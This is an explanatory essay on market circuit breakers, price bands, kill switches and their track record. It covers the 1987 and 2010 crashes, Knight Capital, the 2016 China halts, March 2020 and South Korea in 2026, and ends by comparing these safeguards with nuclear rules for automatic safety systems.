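### The 1987 crash and the rules for the whole market

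On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent in a day (HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?*). No rule halted trading when prices fell by a set amount, so anyone who wanted a halt had to argue for one during the crash. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market circuit breakers the following year, according to Fortune (2020).

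The current rules use the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, and measure its fall from the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), they are meant to coordinate a halt when a severe fall might exhaust the market's liquidity. The table shows what each level triggers, with an example in which the index closed at 6,000 the day before. All times are in New York time.

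| Fall | Index level in the example | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The halts cover stocks, options and futures at the same time, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. If only one exchange stopped trading, sellers could take their orders to another.

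These halts are automatic partly because prices can fall too quickly for officials to discuss a halt. On 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent soon after the opening. When a fall of that size takes hours, officials would have time for discussion, but they would need every exchange to agree, and any halt helps some traders and hurts others. Settling the threshold in advance is easier because nobody knows then who will gain from it.

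Outside regular hours, S&P 500 futures have a price limit instead. According to NBC Miami, once they have fallen 7 per cent overnight, they trade again only if someone is willing to buy at the limit price.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Two US regulators, the SEC for securities and the CFTC for futures, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the main part of the regulators' account.

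The market was already volatile when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

Under that rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell even more. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If its sales alarmed other traders and volume rose to 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500. High volume did not reliably show that the market could absorb more sales, because some of that volume came from fast traders selling contracts to one another.

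The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. If that was 9 per cent of volume, the whole market must have been trading about 30,000 a minute. The table lists the events in order, in New York time. The prices of the two individual stocks come from CME Group.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' orders have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level that morning, and the exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading |
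| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to rise |
| 2:47:15 | Shares in Procter & Gamble reach their low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the plunge |

At 2:45:28 the remaining buyers wanted less than $60 million worth of contracts, while the fund still had about $2.2 billion worth to sell.

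Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that the most active fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. But the intermediaries, who normally buy from one investor and soon sell to another, together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The evidence on this point is strong because it covers the whole market for the contract. It does not independently confirm the regulators' account, which drew partly on an early version of the same study.

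The fund's role is still disputed. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite research that found about half its orders would.

### How much of the recovery the pause explains

The five-second pause came from a CME safeguard called *stop logic*. CME's computer checks whether the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction, or roughly half a per cent. If they would, trading pauses before the orders execute. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

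The timing is the best evidence that the pause helped. The price had fallen for 13 minutes and steadied as soon as trading resumed. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the end of its selling can't explain why the fall stopped. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal. The pause also interrupted the chain of stop-loss orders and let buyers' orders build up before the next trade.

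Other evidence suggests the pause had a smaller effect. FIA also reports that the order book remained much thinner than before the crash, so the pause did not restore normal liquidity. It barely slowed the fund's program, because stopping trading for five seconds cuts a minute's volume by only about a twelfth. The E-mini was also so cheap by then that buyers might have returned anyway.

The pause probably helped to end the fall when it did, but nobody can tell from a single event how much further the price would have fallen without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

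An alert trader could have sent an order during the five-second pause but could hardly have found out why the market was falling. Computers probably sent most of the new orders. The pause was therefore more like a relay's action than a 15-minute halt is.

The pause did not cover individual stocks. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture under its own rule for stocks whose prices were moving sharply, but other exchanges kept trading, and orders went to them instead. CME Group notes that these stocks kept falling while its futures were already rising. The comparison makes CME's own safeguard look good, but the recorded prices support it.

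Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades that were more than 60 per cent off. Unlike a Patriot crew, an exchange can undo some mistakes afterwards. But it has to set a cutoff, and under this rule a sale at 59 per cent below the 2:40 price would have stood.

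### Price bands for single stocks

The exchanges first responded with a trial scheme that halted trading in individual stocks. They then replaced it with *limit up-limit down*, according to an SEC staff paper. The SEC approved this as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. Because it applies to every exchange, traders cannot avoid it by sending their orders elsewhere.

The scheme sets a band around each stock's recent price and prevents trades outside it. The *reference price* is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band is then:

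price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

Among stocks priced above $3, the band is 5 per cent for those in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, and 10 per cent for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heavy, the 5 per cent band doubles to 10 per cent.

A stock in the 5 per cent group with a reference price of $40 has a band of $38 to $42. If selling suddenly overwhelms the buyers, the sequence might be:

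| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The stock trades at about $40 |
| 11:00:20 | The best remaining buyer offers $37.90, which is outside the band, so nobody can sell at that price |
| 11:00:22 | Sellers cut their price to $38, the bottom of the band, and a *limit state* begins |
| 11:00:37 | After 15 seconds, some of the shares on sale at $38 remain unsold, so the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause |
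| 11:05:37 | An auction reopens trading at $37.20 |

During the limit state, anyone can still buy at $38. Trading continues without a pause if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on sale at that price or the sellers withdraw them. The same rules apply in reverse when a price rises to the top of its band.

In the auction, the exchange collects orders and sets the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want 2,000 shares at up to $38, 5,000 at up to $37.20 and 4,000 at up to $36.50. Sellers offer 3,000 at any price, 4,000 at $37.20 or more and 3,000 at $38 or more. Only 2,000 shares could trade at $38, for lack of buyers, and only 3,000 at $36.50, for lack of sellers. At $37.20 buyers want and sellers offer 7,000 shares, so that becomes the price.

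The reopening price is also the next reference price, according to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site. Five per cent of $37.20 is $1.86, so the new band runs from $35.34 to $39.06. If the auction fails, the exchange can extend the pause by five minutes (LULD Plan).

Because the reference price follows the market, the bands pause trading in sudden falls but not slow ones. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so the stock reaches its 5 per cent band only if it falls by about 2 per cent a minute. At 1 per cent a minute, it could lose a third of its value in 40 minutes without a pause. The market-wide rule instead measures the size of the day's fall, regardless of how long it took.

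The 15-second wait filters out brief disturbances. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only about 11 per cent as many pauses. Pausing trading as soon as a stock reached its limit would have caused up to nine times as many. The wait is acceptable because the bands are already blocking trades at worse prices.

Pauses were about five times as frequent per minute in the first 15 minutes of the day as later. Most were in smaller companies, while the 1,000 or so large companies in the 5 per cent group together had fewer than one a day. Limit states rose by 29 per cent from 2024 and pauses by 22 per cent, but the committee saw no need to change the daytime bands.

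### Wider bands for overnight trading

Several US exchanges began overnight trading on 6 December 2026, in a session that runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (Hürriyet Daily News, *US stock markets launch overnight trading*, 2026). Overnight trading already existed on private venues, but it made up only 0.8 per cent of all trading between April and June. With so few buyers and sellers, a modest order can move the price a long way.

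The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary rules for overnight trading. The exchange that lists a stock calculates its price bands from two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized sale by 7:45 p.m. For most stocks, the lower band is 20 per cent below the lower of these prices, and the upper band is 20 per cent above the higher. If a stock closed at $40 and its last such sale was at $38, its bands would stay at $30.40 and $48 all night.

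Trading does not pause automatically when a stock's price reaches an overnight band, but the listing exchange may call a halt if, for example, orders keep arriving at prices outside the band. A halted stock stays closed for the rest of the session, so that trading resumes when more people are in the market.

This division of labour is sensible because the band blocks the worst trades immediately, while officials can take their time deciding whether to call a halt. But the stock in the example could fall 24 per cent below its official close without a pause for people to think. The exchanges plan to study the first months of overnight trading before they propose permanent rules.

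The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements, many of which come before the market opens. The daytime bands start at 9:30.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Trading halts protect investors from a disorderly market but do not fix a broker's faulty software. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading volume in US-listed stocks, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how faulty software led to the loss.

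Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened at 9:30, the new orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested it, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

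Knight had received a warning an hour and a half earlier. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm when the limit was passed, and the screen's figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

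The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made matters worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In the grid, relays disconnect a faulty line before engineers look for the cause. Knight left its trading system running while staff searched for the problem, and lost about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect it. As in Ohio in 2003, people could have acted but spent the time trying to understand what was wrong.

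Halting individual stocks would not have solved Knight's problem. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the trading. But if one of them had been halted, the faulty server could still have traded the other 153.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A *pre-trade limit* blocks an order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC has required brokers to have these limits since 2011, under a rule it adopted six months after the flash crash. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

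Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion:

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million a second

At that average rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second. Automatically enforcing a limit that low might have stopped legitimate trading too often. But even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. The loss would then have been about $7 million instead of $460 million, if it grew at a steady rate.

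A *kill switch* stops all orders from a system or a whole firm at once. It can work automatically, or a person can trigger it. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic version that shut down some of its strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the order-sending system had nothing similar.

The SEC's rule makes the broker responsible for controlling its own access to the market, so the firm is the first to decide whether to disconnect. The SEC's criticism of Knight implies that technology staff should know in advance when they may use the switch, and should not first have to find the fault or persuade a senior manager. Using it by mistake leaves customers' orders unfilled and may leave the firm holding shares it meant to sell. For Knight, that would probably have cost little compared with what it lost by waiting.

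Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the regulator brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send wrong orders.

### Who sets the limits and who restarts trading

People make the main choices before and after an automatic halt. A committee of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, writes the single-stock rules, and the SEC must approve any change.

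| Safeguard | Who sets the limits | What happens automatically | What people may decide at the time | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Exchanges, with SEC approval | All trading stops at the set fall | Nothing about the set levels | After 15 minutes, or on a later trading day |
| Daytime price bands | Exchanges and FINRA, with SEC approval | The band blocks trades outside it, and a pause follows after 15 seconds at the limit | The listing exchange may pause a stock in some other cases | Auction at the listing exchange |
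| Overnight price bands | Exchanges and FINRA, with SEC approval | The band blocks trades outside it | The listing exchange may halt the stock | After the overnight session |
| Pause in E-mini futures | CME | Trading stops for a few seconds | Nothing during the pause | Auction |
| Broker's pre-trade limits | The broker | The system rejects orders over the limit | Staff may disconnect the system | The broker reconnects it |

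The main case that the daytime rules leave to discretion is the *straddle state*, in which only one side of the market is outside the band. If it continues, the listing exchange can choose whether to pause the stock. In the $40 example, a straddle state lasted for two seconds, while the best buyer offered $37.90 but sellers still wanted more than $38.

There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, about 4,150 each trading day. Officials could not have examined each one as it happened, so in practice they can judge only the few that last. Some stocks stay in a straddle state for much of the day, which gives an exchange plenty of time to decide.

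## Do automatic trading halts do more good than harm?

Trading halts give investors time to think, but investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Which effect is stronger seems to depend mainly on how the exchange sets the rule. Rarely triggered halts have done little visible harm and may have helped. In 2016, China set its thresholds low and close together, which probably made a fall in prices worse. The regulator dropped the rule after four trading days.

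### What a halt can and cannot do

According to IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, the first US market circuit breakers were meant partly to provide an "enhanced opportunity to assess information". A halt therefore helps only if something useful happens during it, such as news arriving or buyers noticing that a share has become cheap. The reopening auction also lets a large sale meet many buyers at once.

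A halt may also stop a *market run*, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. Suppose a share is worth $40 to anyone who keeps it, but an investor thinks other people's sales are about to push the price to $35. The investor then has a reason to sell at $38, and if enough people do the same, the price does fall to $35. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes halts as the standard tool against such runs, but calls them "ill-understood and understudied".

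Halts are less useful against broken software like Knight Capital's, which can go on trading any stock that is still open.

Halts do the most harm to people who need to sell. Suppose an investor has bought $100,000 of shares with $20,000 of their own money and $80,000 of borrowed money. A 7 per cent fall loses the investor $7,000. If the lender demands repayment during a halt, the investor can't sell the shares to raise the money, and may have to sell something else in a market that is still open. A halt in one market can therefore spread the selling to others.

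### How a threshold can attract prices

If investors fear being locked in by a trading halt, their sales can push prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) illustrates it with a trader in China on 4 January 2016. A rule took effect that day that halted trading after a 5 per cent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move.

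If the market starts to fall, a trader who fears being unable to sell during a halt wants to sell before it begins. Other traders reason the same way, so some who would have waited until the afternoon sell in the morning. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold and make a halt more likely. That gives the remaining shareholders more reason to sell, even if nobody has learned anything bad about the companies.

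Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, put this idea into a formal model. It has two kinds of investor, who know the same facts but disagree about how fast the value of shares will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. If trading never stops, the price is a weighted average of what each group would pay:

price = 1 / (wO / PO + wP / PP)

PO is the price if everyone were an optimist, and PP is the price if everyone were a pessimist. The weights wO and wP are the two groups' shares of total wealth. If the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth and would pay $100, while the pessimists would pay $98, the price is 1 / (0.9 / 100 + 0.1 / 98), or $99.80.

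If a fall closes the market for the rest of the day, a different equation applies:

price at closure = the lower of PO and PP

Optimists won't hold shares with borrowed money during a halt, because a further fall could leave them unable to repay, so they sell beforehand until they have no debts. The price must then fall to $98 before pessimists will put all their own wealth into shares. That is 1.8 per cent lower than it would have been without the halt, although neither group has changed its mind about what the shares are worth. The drop is larger when pessimists own less of the wealth, because without the halt their opinion would have had less influence on the price.

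Investors anticipate this, so the optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold. This increases *volatility*, the typical size of price swings. In the model's main example, news alone produces a volatility of 3 per cent a day. Without a halt, price volatility never goes much above 3.2 per cent. With a halt triggered by a 5 per cent fall, it reaches 6 per cent at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5 per cent three-quarters of the way through, because investors would be locked in for less time.

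Higher volatility in turn makes a halt more likely. For a price that moves at random without a trend, the chance of reaching the threshold within a given time is:

chance = 2 × Φ(−distance / (volatility × √time))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and time is in trading days. Suppose the index is 1 per cent above the threshold, and take the next half-hour, which is a thirteenth of a US trading day. With a volatility of 3 per cent, the chance of a halt is 23 per cent. With a volatility of 6 per cent, it is 55 per cent. (This overstates the effect, because in the model volatility reaches 6 per cent only at the threshold itself.)

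An exchange that chooses its halt threshold using prices from a time when it had no halts will underestimate how often the new rule will stop trading.

The model leaves out most of the benefits of halts. Its investors never panic or lack information, so they gain nothing from a pause to think. Its halts also close the market for the rest of the day, which is much more frightening for someone in debt than a 15-minute halt. Even so, halts in the model make very large price ranges within a day less likely, and they stop investors with mistaken beliefs from losing more money by trading on those beliefs. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), concludes that the overall effect of halts on investors' welfare can be negative or positive.

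Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the team tested the model on trading in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. The researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached the threshold, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility increased at a growing rate.

The magnet effect predicts this pattern. The test also draws on more data, because it uses every approach to a threshold instead of only the few days when trading stopped. But the market comes close to a threshold only on days of very bad news, when prices would swing more anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the extra volatility came from fear of a halt.

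### Thresholds set too close together

The United States made the same mistake before China did. In 1997, US rules stopped trading for half an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points and for an hour if it fell by 550. The exchanges had chosen those figures in January, when they were equal to falls of 5.4 and 8.5 per cent. By October the index had risen so much that a 350-point fall was only 4.5 per cent.

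On 27 October 1997, the first halt began at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had lost another 200 points, reaching the second threshold and closing the market for the day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), an official review by the exchanges and FINRA, the industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell after the first halt.

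SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running out. They also noted that the Dow had fallen by as much as 4.54 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945. By that standard, the halt was a false action. The computers followed the rule correctly, but the rule no longer worked as its designers had intended, like the relay settings that failed to allow for heavier loads on the lines. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

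In January 2016, China's two thresholds for halting trading were only two percentage points apart. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index reached the second threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached both thresholds again. The market was open for only 14 minutes that day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

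That evening the regulator suspended the rule. It said the rule had amplified volatility instead of having the expected effect, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. By then share prices had fallen 12 per cent in Shanghai and 15 per cent in Shenzhen since the end of December.

Some of that fall would probably have happened without the halts. During an earlier slump, the authorities had banned shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a company from selling, and that ban was about to expire. Monash Lens cites analysts who thought its end could release more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. Anyone who expected those sales had a good reason to sell first. Researchers who have studied the intraday prices disagree about whether there was also a magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found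 that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

Even without a magnet effect, the design was poor. A market that has just fallen 5 per cent can easily fall another 2 per cent when it reopens, so investors mainly took the first halt as a warning that they might soon be unable to sell. An official who stopped trading by hand at the same two levels would have given them the same warning. However, the automatic rule made a magnet effect more likely in one way, because everyone knew exactly where the thresholds were.

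### Halts that restarted without enough information

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US markets had 1,278 trading halts, most of them in exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a collection of shares, and investors can buy and sell the fund itself like a share. Traders normally keep its price close to the value of those shares, because they can profit from any difference. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, which means many of them stopped trading several times.

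Share prices were falling around the world that day, and the New York Stock Exchange opened many stocks late. To prevent a disorderly opening, it relied partly on people setting opening prices by hand. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares that the funds owned did not start trading there when the market opened.

Someone asked to buy a fund at 9:35 could therefore see current prices for only some of its holdings. Suppose half the holdings had fallen 4 per cent and the other half had not yet traded. A fair price for the fund would be 4 per cent lower if the second half had also fallen 4 per cent, but 12 per cent lower if it had fallen 20 per cent. A cautious buyer would offer the lower price or not trade. The automatic rule paused trading in funds when their prices then dropped sharply, but a five-minute pause helped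 little if the missing share prices had still not appeared when it ended.

Slow openings in New York do not fully explain the extreme price swings, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also had them, and all the stocks it holds are listed on Nasdaq. Still, the main weakness seems to have been how trading restarted after halts. A rule that reopens trading after a fixed time relies on buyers knowing more by then.

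Exchanges later tried to fix this by setting price limits on their reopening auctions and extending an auction when its price would fall outside them. In March 2020, two exchanges used such limits for funds and Nasdaq did not. The working group found that funds with the limits were less likely to be paused again within half an hour of reopening. The funds on those exchanges may have differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the limits helped.

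### Four halts in March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough to stop all US stock trading four times in eight trading days. The table gives the working group's figures, with all falls measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Index down 7% | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
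| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The mechanism worked. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly each time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The thresholds were also far enough apart, since the index never reached the second one at 13 per cent. If the United States had used China's thresholds and prices had taken the same path, the market would have closed for the day on all four dates. On 18 March, that would have locked investors in at a 7 per cent loss, whereas the index actually recovered to finish 5.2 per cent down.

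It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed anyone. Partly because volatility fell after trading resumed, the working group concluded that they appeared to have done so without causing harm. But its summary exaggerates the drop. The conclusions compare volatility after the halts with that of the quiet markets of January, while the detailed analysis found that only funds came near that level. Volatility elsewhere settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

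The group also looked for a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent, then recovered before reaching the 7 per cent threshold. On the days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed but stopped short of the 13 per cent threshold. The group took this as a sign that prices were settling independently of the thresholds, and saw no evidence of a magnet effect at either one. It drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which the market has never reached.

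This is a weak test. A magnet effect makes a halt more likely but not certain, so one day on which the index turned back proves little, and falls after a halt don't show why people sold before it. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, and followed bad news overnight, so investors had hardly any time to sell in anticipation of a halt. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The group's members also had an interest in the answer, since they came from the exchanges that run the system and the firms that trade on them.

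Outside researchers reached mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices rose just after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, so the study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is more favourable, but it comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members are exchanges.

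Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that trading in March 2020 showed no obvious signs of dysfunction and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee had suggested raising the first threshold from 7 to 10 per cent, partly because of what happened in China. Based on the prices in the table, the higher threshold would have triggered one halt in March 2020 instead of four. If Chen is right, the other three were unnecessary, but an unnecessary halt does little harm because it delays trading by only 15 minutes.

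Trading can also move elsewhere when one market reaches its price limit. Before three of the halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight by 5 per cent, their limit at the time, so nobody could sell them at a lower price. Investors could still trade a fund that follows the same index, and the fund's price moved by as much as 10 per cent before the stock market opened. That October CME widened the futures limit to 7 per cent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks after a market-wide halt, to give stock traders a price to go by.

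### Repeated halts in South Korea in 2026

US markets halted trading because of a market-wide fall on only five days between 1988 and 2020. South Korea's exchange had done so ten times in 2026 by 6 November, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The tenth halt came that day, three minutes after the opening.

The Korean rules resemble the American ones. An 8 per cent fall lasting more than a minute stops trading for 20 minutes, and a 10-minute auction follows. A 15 per cent fall does the same, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

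South Korea also has a milder measure called a *sidecar*, which suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes after a large move in futures. On 28 July the main index, the KOSPI, opened down 5.3 per cent. A sidecar began early in the session, but the index kept falling and reached the 8 per cent threshold at about 10:15. The next day, a sidecar again failed to prevent a full halt.

*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' claim that investors rush to place orders before a sidecar starts, which is the magnet effect. Orders may also pile up during the five-minute pause and arrive together afterwards. But the economist Shin Se-don said a correction was inevitable after the market had overheated so much, whatever the safeguards did.

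The two days in July make sidecars look worse than the full count does. By the end of that month, the country's two main markets had had 72 sidecars but only about eight full halts, so at most about one sidecar in nine could have led to a halt. The comparison is rough because some of the 72 sidecars followed sharp rises, which could not lead to a halt.

The settings for South Korea's sidecar are probably out of date. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, notes that the rules date from 2001, before high-speed trading became common. The KOSPI had triggered 49 sidecars in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the financial crisis. When sidecars are this frequent, investors can no longer take one as a sign that something unusual has happened.

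It is less clear that the full halt needs a wider threshold. Chen advises setting thresholds by how much prices normally move, which would favour a wider one in such a volatile year. But an 8 per cent fall is large even in a volatile year, and the halts lasted only 20 minutes. When a single major stock moves too far, Hong Kong's exchange lets trading continue within a price band for five minutes instead of halting it, so investors have less reason to fear being locked in.

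### The missing comparison

No one can observe the same day with and without a halt. On 15 October 2026, a halt interrupted a fall in the KOSDAQ, South Korea's market for smaller companies. By the following afternoon the index had risen more than 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). The halt may have stopped a panic, or the selling may have been nearly over already.

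Comparing prices before and after a halt does not show whether the halt helped. Halts begin when markets are most volatile, and extreme volatility usually subsides after a while whether or not anyone intervenes, so almost any measure taken at that point will seem to work.

A better method is to compare stocks that stopped trading with similar ones that did not. This is possible for single-stock halts, but a market-wide halt leaves no US stocks trading for comparison. Researchers can instead estimate what an efficient price would have been. Winkelmann (2025) did this for E-mini futures and found that when news set off a halt, the price took longer to reach its new level and then overshot it. This is evidence that halts can do harm, but only if the estimated efficient price is right.

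Every conclusion is less certain because there have been so few events. China's rule halted trading on two days, and all four US halts of 2020 came during one crisis. The evidence against closely spaced thresholds is the most convincing, because they failed in a similar way in two countries 18 years apart and the model provides a possible explanation.

### How officials have done without a rule

Automatic halts should be judged against what people would do in their place. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from March 2020, when the stock exchanges' computers halted trading automatically but CME's staff had to halt futures by hand. The staff were already on a conference call with the New York Stock Exchange before each halt and only had to respond to an announcement. They still took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

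A minute's delay matters little before a 15-minute halt, but it would rule out a five-second pause like the one in the 2010 flash crash. CME's minute is close to the best that people can do, since officials who had to judge whether the market needed a halt and persuade the other exchanges would take much longer.

When markets crashed in 1987, there was no agreed rule for halting trading. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady found that the disorder itself had acted as unplanned halts, because the markets could no longer handle the selling. It recommended designing coordinated halts in advance, so that investors would not depend on "chaos and system failure" to stop trading.

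Leaving the decision to officials does not prevent investors from trying to sell first. Chinese officials banned large shareholders from selling, and the ban's approaching end gave other investors a reason to sell. If officials could halt trading at any moment, nervous investors might start selling well before they would have under a published threshold.

People do have an advantage when there is time to look for evidence that a halt is needed. Chen argues that the size of a fall is a poor guide on its own, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. A computer can check some of these, such as whether buyers' orders are disappearing, but others call for judgement. People can also recognise that a rule is failing. China's automatic system would have closed the market again after the next 7 per cent fall, but officials had the evening of 7 January to consider what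 had happened and switched the system off before trading resumed.

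## How can designers decide which actions are too fast for human approval?

CME's staff took about a minute to halt futures trading by hand in March 2020, when they only had to respond to an announcement. Nuclear regulators assume that people facing an accident need much longer. In many countries, the designer of a nuclear power station normally may not count on operators to act in the first 30 minutes. Any safety system needed sooner must start automatically.

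### Thirty minutes without operators

The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its version of this rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), its guidance for inspectors. A safety system must start by itself and have enough capacity to run for half an hour without help. A designer might therefore specify a larger tank of cooling water, so that operators have more time to think and don't have to find more water early in the accident.

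The 30-minute figure is a convention. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, because the time needed would depend on the accident and the plant. The rule is based on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and have many alarms to deal with but do not yet understand the situation.

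Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault. The crew takes 12 minutes to work out what has happened and four to respond, so it finishes 17 minutes after the fault. The designer, however, must assume that the response starts no earlier than 30 minutes after the alarm and so finishes at minute 35. If the response must be finished by minute 40 to keep the plant safe, the designer may leave the action to people. If it must be finished by minute 25, the action should be automatic, even though this crew would have finished with eight minutes to spare.

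During the half hour, operators may still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or restart one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators wrongly believed the reactor had too much water and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

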